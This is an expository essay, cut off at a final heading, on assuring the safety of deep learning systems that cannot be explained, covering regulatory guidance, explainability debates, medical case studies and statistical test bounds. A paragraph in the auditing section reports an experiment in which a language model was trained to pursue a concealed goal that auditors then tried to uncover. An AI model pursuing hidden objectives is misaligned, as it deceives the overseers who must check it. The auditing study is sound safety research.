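# Assuring the safety of deep learning systems while their decisions cannot yet be explained

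## Why deep learning decisions are hard to explain and what safety assurance loses

Deep learning produces software from examples rather than from instructions written by engineers. The engineers collect a large set of inputs, often labelled with the right answers, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numbers until the program's outputs mostly match those answers. The resulting programs find tumours in scans, recognise pedestrians for driverless cars and, in the form of large language models, write text and operate other software. They often work very well, but nobody, including the engineers who built them, can reliably say why one produced a particular output.

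This is a problem for anyone who has to decide whether such a system is safe enough to use. Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An explanation is an account of how a system came to a particular output, in terms a person can understand. Much of conventional assurance depends on explanations, which are easy to produce for ordinary software because people wrote the rules, but hard to produce for deep learning.

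### From examples to weights

A deep network consists of layers of simple units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b is one more stored number. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The last layer delivers the answer, perhaps one score for "pedestrian" and another for "no pedestrian".

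At the start, the weights are random and the scores are worthless. Training then repeats a loop. The training program runs a labelled photograph through the network, measures the error with a formula, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Nobody gives the network a description of a leg or a pram. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, early layers of an image network might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into patterns such as faces. A large language model goes through a similar loop with text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous number of examples, and later rounds reward outputs that people prefer or that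 a checker can mark as correct.

A deep network is usually called a "black box", which is slightly misleading, because its owner can print every weight and write out every multiplication behind a decision. That record would be nearly useless, since a weight of 0.37 between two neurons in the ninth layer means nothing on its own. In a conventional program, a reader can tell what a line such as "if pressure exceeds 80 bar, open the relief valve" is for and what would happen without it. In a network, one weight may play a part in handling pedestrians, lamp posts and shadows, and whatever corresponds to "pedestrian" is spread over a great many weights. Bengio and colleagues give this spreading, across billions or trillions of numbers, as the reason researchers struggle to isolate the parts of a general-purpose model responsible for a given behaviour.

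### What conventional assurance relies on

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, describes the conventional method well in its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Engineers start from the hazards and derive written safety requirements. They break each requirement into more detailed ones and trace these to the code that carries them out, checking for mistakes at every step to catch each one near its source. Then they test the code, and in the stricter industries they also measure how much of it the tests have run. IET concedes that these steps cannot prove a program free of errors unless it is relatively simple. The method is still useful because conventional code behaves predictably over a known range of inputs, so engineers can infer a good deal about its behavior at 60 and 100 bar from tests at 79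 and 81.

A written requirement for a vision system can be little more precise than "identify the humans in an image", according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator. Nobody can write a rule that covers every arrangement of pixels, and Adelard points out that anyone who could would probably not need AI. The training data therefore becomes the real specification. If the photographs include few wheelchair users, the network in effect has a requirement that differs from the written one in a way nobody has documented.

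Conventional requirements have gaps too. IET's example is "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which does not allow for a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. But in conventional software, an engineer can trace the unwanted behaviour to the requirement that caused it. IET also raises an arguably worse problem. Safety requirements concern dangerous states, which operators do not let a plant or vehicle enter in normal use. Data from normal use therefore reveals least about the behaviour these requirements cover.

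Tracing fails because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, people cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits any direct link between a requirement and its implementation. This matters most when something goes wrong. In conventional code, an engineer finds the faulty line, corrects it and retests whatever depends on it. A network has no such line, and Adelard doubts that the word "fault" applies, using "error" instead for any behaviour that departs from the design intent. To correct an error, engineers have to change the data or the model and train again, which can alter the behaviour on every input, including those that the old network got right. For all but the simplest models, nobody can predict how the behaviour will change. Adelard therefore finds it more practical to treat a network's failures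 as if they were random, though in principle they are systematic.

Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, also fails as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Suppose a conventional program contains the instruction "if altitude is below 500 metres, sound the alarm". A test at 1,000 metres never runs the alarm code, so coverage stays below 100%, and the gap prompts the tester to try a lower altitude. A standard network has no such branches, and the computer performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for a photograph of a child as for one of a blank wall. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. The tester then has no gap to guide the choice of the next photograph.

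Testers could try to cover the possible inputs instead of the code. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier Adelard study for the same regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives two reasons why this does not work for complex inputs:

- There are far too many of them. A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 10^24,000 possible versions.
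- The output often jumps abruptly between similar inputs, so two neighbouring tests can both pass while a failure sits between them.

Researchers have shown this fragility by altering images in ways too slight for a person to notice but enough to change the classification. ONR cautions that the best-known demonstrations would not work in practice, because rounding the pixel values to whole numbers destroys the effect. Later work produced alterations that survive the rounding. Black-box evidence, which comes only from a model's inputs and outputs, therefore cannot show that a network is right on every input, though it can support a statistical claim about how often the network is wrong.

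Engineers can still use some conventional assurance methods to check the software a network runs on, for instance by analysing the code to prove that certain crashes cannot happen. These checks are worth doing because software errors can be dangerous. ONR cites a robotics system in which a "not a number" error, the result of an invalid calculation, could cause uncontrolled acceleration. But the checks only establish that the computer does the arithmetic correctly, and a network can still fail to detect a pedestrian when its arithmetic is correct.

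### Knowing why it acted and knowing what it will do

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects companies that run nuclear sites to understand what their safety systems can and cannot do. ONR distinguishes two possible meanings of "understand": knowing why a product took an action, and knowing it well enough to predict what it will do on a given input. Explainable AI research aims to explain why a product acted as it did, while testing every possible input would, in theory, make its behavior predictable. In 2021, ONR judged neither feasible for most commercial AI products.

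It is possible to predict what something will do without being able to explain it, and to explain it without being able to predict it. Doctors can predict a drug's effects from trials without knowing how it works, and an investigator can explain one crash convincingly without being able to foresee the next. Prediction matters more directly for safety, because the harm comes from what the system does next. Explanation matters because it could extend prediction beyond the tested cases. If engineers knew that a system for reading scans responds to the outline of a tumour and is unaffected by the hospital's label in the corner of the image, they would have some reason to expect it to work in another hospital.

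ONR then proposes three levels of understanding for the people responsible for a system in a safety role. The level they need depends on how much the system does without human approval and how critical its function is.

| Level | What the responsible people should understand | Feasible in 2021, according to ONR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product's reliability in its application, as a probability, and the metrics behind that figure; how the product uses machine learning; whether it goes on learning in operation | Yes |
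| 2 | The scope of the training data in detail, and so the circumstances in which the product is extrapolating; the reasons for its decisions, at a high level | Yes |
| 3 | Past and hypothetical decisions, step by step, with reasons a person can follow | Probably not, for most commercial products |

ONR illustrates the point about training data with a rover that has never trained in snow, so sending it there is dangerous. For high-level reasons, its example is a system that picks the fastest route and logs the alternatives. The route example favours the claim that level 2 was feasible, because a route planner minimises a quantity that its designers chose, so its reason is available from the start. A deep network that labels a shadow on a scan as harmless has no comparable reason to log. For deep networks, the claim therefore looks sound for training data but doubtful for high-level reasons.

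### Where an explanation might come from

The most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually produced the system's output. An explanation can be clear and plausible but still unfaithful, and readers cannot easily tell when it is.

The safest course is to build a model that people can read from the start. Adelard's example is the decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the temperature above 300 degrees?" in which each answer leads to another question or to the final decision. The path through the tree is a faithful explanation of the decision because it is also the calculation that produced it. Trees work best on inputs that mean something individually, like temperatures or ages. A single pixel means almost nothing, which is a large part of why engineers turned to deep networks for images. A tree with thousands of branches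 is also hard to read.

Engineers can apply explanation methods to an existing deep network. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For images, the result is usually a heat map with the influential regions in bright colours. One technique covers patches of the image in turn and records how far the network's score drops. Another calculates how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Both show where the influential pixels are, but not what about them mattered. The map also comes from a separate calculation, which may not match the one the network used to reach its decision.

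Other researchers analyse the network's internals, an approach usually called interpretability. They look for patterns of neuron activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as wheels or a foreign language, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. This comes closest to examining the mechanism directly, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the techniques require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when used incorrectly.

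Language models, unlike image classifiers, can produce an account of their own reasoning. Developers now train many of them to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. Bengio and colleagues give an example, adapted from real output, in which a model solves a riddle about a coffee bean. The model writes that a pencil and a candle seem to fit well because being high up or drowned is not key to them, and then correctly answers with the coffee bean. The remark makes no sense as a reason for rejecting pencils and candles. One example proves little, but there is a more general reason for caution, which is that rewarding a model for correct final answers does not reward it for accurately describing how it reached them.

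### The state of explanation, and what to do meanwhile

Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence published before December 2025, conclude that researchers still cannot reliably explain why general-purpose models produce particular outputs, and often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. They note that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a general-purpose model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Adelard, writing for the nuclear sector in March 2026, goes further and says that current AI technologies, except decision trees and similar methods, cannot provide a meaningful explanation of an output at all. The milder claim seems better, because explanation methods exist and sometimes reveal something true, though engineers have no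 dependable way of knowing when they do.

Interim assurance uses other evidence and safeguards while explanations are too weak to rely on, and the responsible people review it as explanations improve. Its first part is extended testing. Testers estimate the failure probability per demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one occasion when its function is needed. They use cases that match the operating profile, meaning the situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. The IET thinks testing alone is unlikely to demonstrate even the minimum failure rates in current safety standards, so interim assurance also depends on its other parts.

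Thresholds are the second part. Developers set a minimum for the correct-response rate, the share of responses that are right, and count it separately for each kind of error where the kinds differ in harm, as a missed tumour differs from a false alarm. A system could meet that minimum by answering only the easy cases. Developers therefore also set a minimum for the answer rate, the share of cases in which the system answers instead of abstaining. Abstention means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or a backup. (The research literature calls the answer rate "coverage", which has nothing to do with the coverage of code.)

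A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system while it is in use and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. Some monitors check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained and tested on, such as snow for ONR's rover. Others keep the outputs within fixed limits. IET expects many applications to need a rule-based protective layer like this.

The remaining part is restricted use, in which the operator confines the system to an operational design domain (the stated conditions in which it is allowed to work) and widens that domain as evidence grows. The safety case combines all this evidence and must disclose the risk that remains after the planned safeguards and checks (the residual risk). Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under European aviation guidance, the regulator already expects additional safety measures to reduce the residual risk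 where full insight into a model's logic may not be achievable.

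## Whether a system must be explainable before it is used

Interim assurance is based on the assumption that people may use a system whose decisions they cannot explain if the other evidence is good enough. Many researchers dispute this, especially in medicine, where patients expect reasons but clinical trials offer another way to justify a treatment. Some researchers hold that demonstrated reliability is enough. Others want only models that people can understand to be used for high-stakes decisions. A third group thinks current explanations are so misleading that assurance must depend mainly on validation anyway.

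### Reliability without explanation

The philosopher Alex London is a prominent defender of the view that reliability is enough. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A diagnosis helps a patient if it is right, whether or not anyone can say how the system reached it.
2. Testing can establish how often a system is right at a given task without any account of its workings.
3. Explanations in medicine are often wrong, because doctors understand the causes of many diseases poorly.
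4. A rule that every system must be explainable would therefore keep some accurate systems from patients and offer little protection in return.

People who argue that a system need not be explainable before it is used often cite drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without fully knowing why it steadies mood. By contrast, surgeons had a plausible explanation for removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it in cancer patients. They thought more surgery would leave less cancer behind, but trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after smaller operations.

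Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the position a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On their account, medical staff are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

- comparison of its results with known solutions and experimental data
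- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or some accident of how people built it
- a record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods cannot justify trust in an opaque system. If a second algorithm draws a heat map to explain a diagnostic system's output, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the algorithm that drew it is opaque too. This is a good argument against methods whose faithfulness nobody has checked, but it does not apply to a decision tree, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. And if testing can show that an opaque diagnostic system is reliable, it could presumably show the same for an opaque explanation method.

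Their own position on transparency is unclear, because they hold that computational reliabilism does not require it but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that the most prominent worry their critics shared was whether reliabilism can be an alternative to transparency.

A reliable result can justify a belief without settling how to act on it. If a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can believe the result and cite safety as their reason. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the argument for relying on such algorithms compelling but still see reasons for fear.

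### Readable models where the stakes are high

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin put the opposing view in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which urges developers to build readable models from the start. The core of the case is this:

1. An explanation added to a black box cannot match it on every input. If it did, people could use the explanation as the model and throw the black box away.
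2. Wherever the two differ, the explanation misinforms the people who rely on it.
3. For many high-stakes problems, a readable model can be about as accurate as a black box.
4. For those problems, developers should therefore use the readable model.

Most of the disagreement is about accuracy. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that accuracy and readability no longer trade off for tabular data, where each column means something, such as age or blood pressure. Among other results, Caruana cites a study of reoffending, co-written by Rudin, in which the best readable models performed about as well as the best black boxes. Durán and Jongsma object that building readable algorithms might defeat the purpose of having AI, but this objection looks weak for tabular data.

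The case for using a system that cannot be explained looks much stronger for scans, where interpretable models perform poorly. A hospital that predicts deaths from patient records can follow Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model today with little loss of accuracy. A hospital that wants help reading mammograms may have to wait for such a model, and in the meantime it will miss some cancers that the better system would have found. Waiting can still be right in some cases. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman suggests that developers may do better to forgo deep learning for some high-stakes decisions.

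Sometimes the law requires a system to be explainable before it is used. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) discusses the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. Citing a failing score is not enough. A black box that cannot isolate those reasons fails this requirement even if it rarely makes mistakes, because the law protects the applicant's ability to understand the refusal as well as the accuracy of the decision.

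### When explanations mislead

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues share Rudin's distrust of added explanations but draw a different conclusion from it. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, report the argument in order to answer it. With the premise it needs about how explanations arise, it runs:

1. Explanations of a deep network usually come from a simpler function that approximates the network's outputs, while the network goes on making the decisions.
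2. A doctor with one patient often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible and has to fall back on intuition.
3. Explanations can still help people who study a model's behaviour over many cases.
4. Confidence in a decision about one patient should therefore rest on validation of the system.

Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, also describe explanations as approximations. Heat maps show why people can't rely on intuition to judge these explanations. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the network may have responded to something else in the same region. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, interviewed in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, complains that people look at the pretty pictures and pick the one they hoped to see.

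Cinà and colleagues accept the point for images but not for health records. If a method singles out a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a doctor understands both and can judge whether they should matter. That is true, but the doctor's judgement only tests whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to how the system reached its decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, offers a milder defence, that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of a system and the accuracy of doctors who work with it. Experiments on heat maps and on clinicians provide direct evidence about whether they do.

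Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but no equally good case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction seems sensible because a doctor who examines the same patient has some chance of catching an error, even if nobody can explain it.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

The best-known case for readable models comes from a project in the mid-1990s. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly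 chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor.)

Another of the models consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. If a hospital had used the rule to send such patients home, they would have lost the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

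The researchers inferred that the neural networks must also have learned that asthma lowers risk, since the pattern was in the data, but nobody found the rule inside the networks. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns that they could not see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. So they used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

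Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a model that is both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate score for each feature of the patient and for a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, xⱼ is a feature such as age, and fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can inspect on a graph. The data covered 14,199 patients, with 46 features each, and 4,352 of these patients formed the test set. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so making the model readable reduced its performance only slightly, if at all.

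The asthma effect appeared again, and the researchers could delete it or redraw its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect this is also because these patients may receive earlier and more aggressive care.

An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed any of this, because the test patients came from the same data as the training patients and had received the same care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is correct for every group of asthma patients in the test set, and a larger test set would only confirm it. Caruana notes that learning such patterns improves the model's test score, and that the original model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what happens under existing care. The hospital needed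 to know what would happen if it changed that care.

### Whether a better trial would have caught it

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that accuracy on old records was the wrong test, but some better tests would also have missed the model's error. In a silent trial, the model makes predictions about current patients, and doctors treat those patients without seeing the predictions. The asthma patients would still have gone to intensive care and survived, so the predictions would have looked excellent.

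If the hospital had monitored the model's accuracy after it began to follow the model, it would probably have noticed a problem, because patients with low risk scores would have started to die. The warning would have come too late for those patients, and it might have been hard to interpret. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that a model's AUC can fall after deployment whether the model harms patients or helps them. If a model directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously went without it, fewer of them die, so the model's original predictions look less accurate.

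A harmful model can also still look accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they don't get the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC stays good or rises.

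A randomised trial that compared deaths under the model with deaths under usual care would have measured the right outcome, but it could have missed the asthma rule if it reported only the average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 patients follow the model's advice, and that the death rate among the 300 with asthma rises from 5% to 20%. That is 45 extra deaths. If better decisions cut the death rate among the other 9,700 from 11% to 10.5%, they prevent about 48 deaths, so the trial would report slightly fewer deaths overall. Its designers would have had to examine asthma patients separately to find the harm, and they would have needed a reason to do so.

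Reading the model revealed that reason before anyone was at risk, but testers could also have found it without seeing inside the network. They could take a patient's record, change asthma from "no" to "yes" and compare the two predictions. With 46 features, they could repeat this for every one in an afternoon, and a doctor could check the results for anything odd. The pneumonia case is therefore stronger evidence for looking for dangerous patterns before a trial than for using readable models. This test isn't available for images, because they have no short list of meaningful features to switch on and off.

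### A trial that needed no explanations

The Swedish MASAI trial is the best evidence on the other side. It randomly assigned women in the national breast screening programme to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram, or to reading supported by a deep network called Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of a different arrangement, reports that Transpara sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support.

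The researchers checked safety before the trial was complete. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women:

| Interim result | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

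The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .052), so the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined. The radiologists' reading workload was also 44% lower in the interim results.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Cancers found between screenings are a better guide, since many of them were missed at screening. Gommers and colleagues published these results for about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, though this difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one, and somewhat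 weaker evidence that it is better for patients.

The researchers learned this without explaining any of the network's scores. The trial also avoided the problem in the pneumonia data, partly because the network was looking for cancers already present and partly because the researchers compared women's outcomes under each arrangement. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the results do not support letting the software read alone. Cancers found between screenings are also so rare that the trial can show little about small groups, even with 106,000 women.

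### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Doctors may prescribe lithium on the strength of trials, so it seems inconsistent to forbid a network with equally good trials. Isaac Kohane, a physician and bioinformatician at Harvard, told Undark that he worries more about false positive and false negative rates over time. If those are good enough, he thinks doctors can use the programs as black boxes "like the rest of medicine". There are several reasons to doubt that networks and drugs are alike in the relevant ways.

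Unlike a drug, a network changes after its trial as developers retrain and update it, so the trial of one version is weak evidence about the next. Developers can freeze the version that passed and treat each update as a new product until tests show otherwise. This works, but it gives up some of the ease of updating that makes software attractive, and a frozen network does not adapt to changes in the world around it.

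Another difficulty is that a system may be less reliable in some hospitals than in others. Durán and Jongsma themselves observe that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. Drugs have a similar problem, because patients in ordinary clinics are often older and sicker than those in trials. Still, the human liver works in much the same way in both cities, while a new scanner or a different way of recording diagnoses can change every input a network receives.

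Biology also makes a drug's effects partly predictable. Half a dose usually has a weaker effect, similar molecules often have similar side effects, and researchers know to watch the liver, kidneys and heart. Networks have no comparable regularities, and their output can change sharply between two nearly identical images. This is probably the most serious weakness in the analogy, because it affects how far anyone can generalise from the cases in a trial. One can reply that biological knowledge is a poor guide too, since many promising drugs fail in trials. Cinà and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from those failures, arguing that because trials are slow, expensive and often unsuccessful, developers should use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients.

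Software has an advantage over drugs because testers can run a network on a million stored scans overnight, or on the same scan with one detail altered, without hurting anyone. Such tests can replace some of the missing biological knowledge, but only for the situations that the testers think to include.

Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, compares deep learning in Undark to magnetic resonance imaging, which doctors use without really understanding it. But the engineers who design the scanners do understand it and can trace a fault, which nobody can do with a deep network. Cinà and colleagues add that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because knowing something about how a machine works helps people control the ways it fails.

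The analogy with drugs also requires more evidence than its supporters sometimes notice. Regulators approve a drug whose mechanism is unexplained because trials have shown what happens to the patients who take it. The evidence for medical AI is often much weaker. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticize several guidelines and reviews for treating accuracy in a validation study as enough to justify using a prediction model. MASAI meets the standard for drugs, but the accuracy figures for the pneumonia networks fall far short of it.

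### What an auditor needs to see

All this assumes that someone outside the developer can check the evidence. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), argue that auditors cannot do this rigorously if they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Such auditors find only the failures that their chosen inputs trigger, cannot study parts of the system separately, and learn little about how to fix what they find. With the weights, auditors can calculate which small change to an input would do most to cause an error, or train a copy a little further to see whether hidden dangerous abilities appear. Casper and colleagues also ask for access to supporting material, including the training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

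An auditor can use a deep learning system's weights to search for failures without being able to interpret them, so access to the system's internals is valuable even while explanations remain poor. Durán and Jongsma called auditing of the code and its functioning "inherently unviable" for AI systems. They are right that no person can follow the computation step by step, but searching for failures this way does not require it.

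Developers have reason to resist giving auditors access to a model's weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through secure interfaces or on the developer's premises, while legally bound to confidentiality. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur are more cautious in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They treat black-box access as the minimum for every audit, because it balances scrutiny against trade secrets and privacy, and would base any further access on the claim the auditor has to test.

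An experiment at Anthropic gives Casper and colleagues some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One team is a very small sample, and because that team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure does not show which mattered more.

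In the pneumonia case, an auditor would have needed an explanation of the data. They could have studied the network's weights for months without learning that asthma patients went straight to intensive care, which any doctor at the hospitals could have told them.

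## How much testing it takes to bound a failure rate

Defending an unexplained system on the grounds that it is reliable requires evidence of how rarely it fails, and a clean test record is weaker evidence than people tend to expect. A network that reads 100 scans without a mistake could still have a true error rate of 1 in 100, because a network with that error rate has a 37% chance of reading all 100 correctly. The number of tests needed depends on how low the failure probability must be, given the harm a failure would do, and on what else the assessors know about the system.

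### The rule of three

Suppose testers want to show that the failure probability per demand is at most p. They pick n cases at random from the operating profile, and the system handles all of them correctly. If its true failure probability were exactly p, it would pass one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse system would be even less likely to pass them all. The testers choose n to make this chance 5%:

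(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Testers need 2,995 clean tests to claim at most one failure in 1,000, and 29,956 to claim at most one in 10,000.

The result gives them "95% confidence" in the claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that this means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a company submitted a hundred networks that were all slightly too unreliable, about five would pass.

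Systems that meet the requirement often fail the same test. A network whose true failure probability is half of p has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p tests without a failure, and one that is ten times better than required still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once. Testers can allow for some failures if they run more tests, about 4.7/p in total for one failure and 6.3/p for two. They should decide how many failures to allow before they start, because continuing after each failure until the results meet the bound gives a bad system several chances to pass.

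### Why one failure per billion hours is out of reach

Some safety requirements are far stricter than one in 10,000. For an aircraft function that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take about 340 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center, makes this case for ordinary software. It considers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one in ten billion per hour. A single copy of such a system would run for 1,141,550 years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. The argument applies equally to deep networks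 because it relies only on a system's inputs and outputs.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts, one of which is to fix each bug as it is found, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the trend. When they did this for six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

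Developers could instead write three versions of a program and take a majority vote, but the versions probably won't fail independently. If they did, and each failed on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would. Deep networks trained on similar photographs probably have the same problem, because a pedestrian who is hard for one network to detect is likely to be hard for the next.

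Testing is more practical when a system acts rarely but each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure falls from 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second to 1.32 years for one that handles a single input a day. A network that reads scans could benefit from this, but testers also need the right answer for every case, and for a suspected tumour that can mean a biopsy or years of follow-up.

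### How far a driverless car must drive

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report on driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. It starts from the death rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

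That is the easiest case because it assumes that nobody dies. Testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Testing injury and crash rates takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches that rate.

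Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with 11 crashes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project's successor, Waymo, had passed 20 million miles on public roads by 2020.

Self-driving cars have since covered distances comparable with RAND's figure. Waymo's published safety data covered about 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. The company reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. This is strong evidence about injuries, though it depends on Waymo's estimate for human drivers. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. Even if nobody had died, 127 million miles would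 only bound the death rate at about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate in RAND's calculation.

Kalra and Paddock's claim was about testing before release. Waymo's mileage does not refute it, because the cars covered most of that distance while they were already carrying passengers, as the company expanded the service.

### What prior confidence adds

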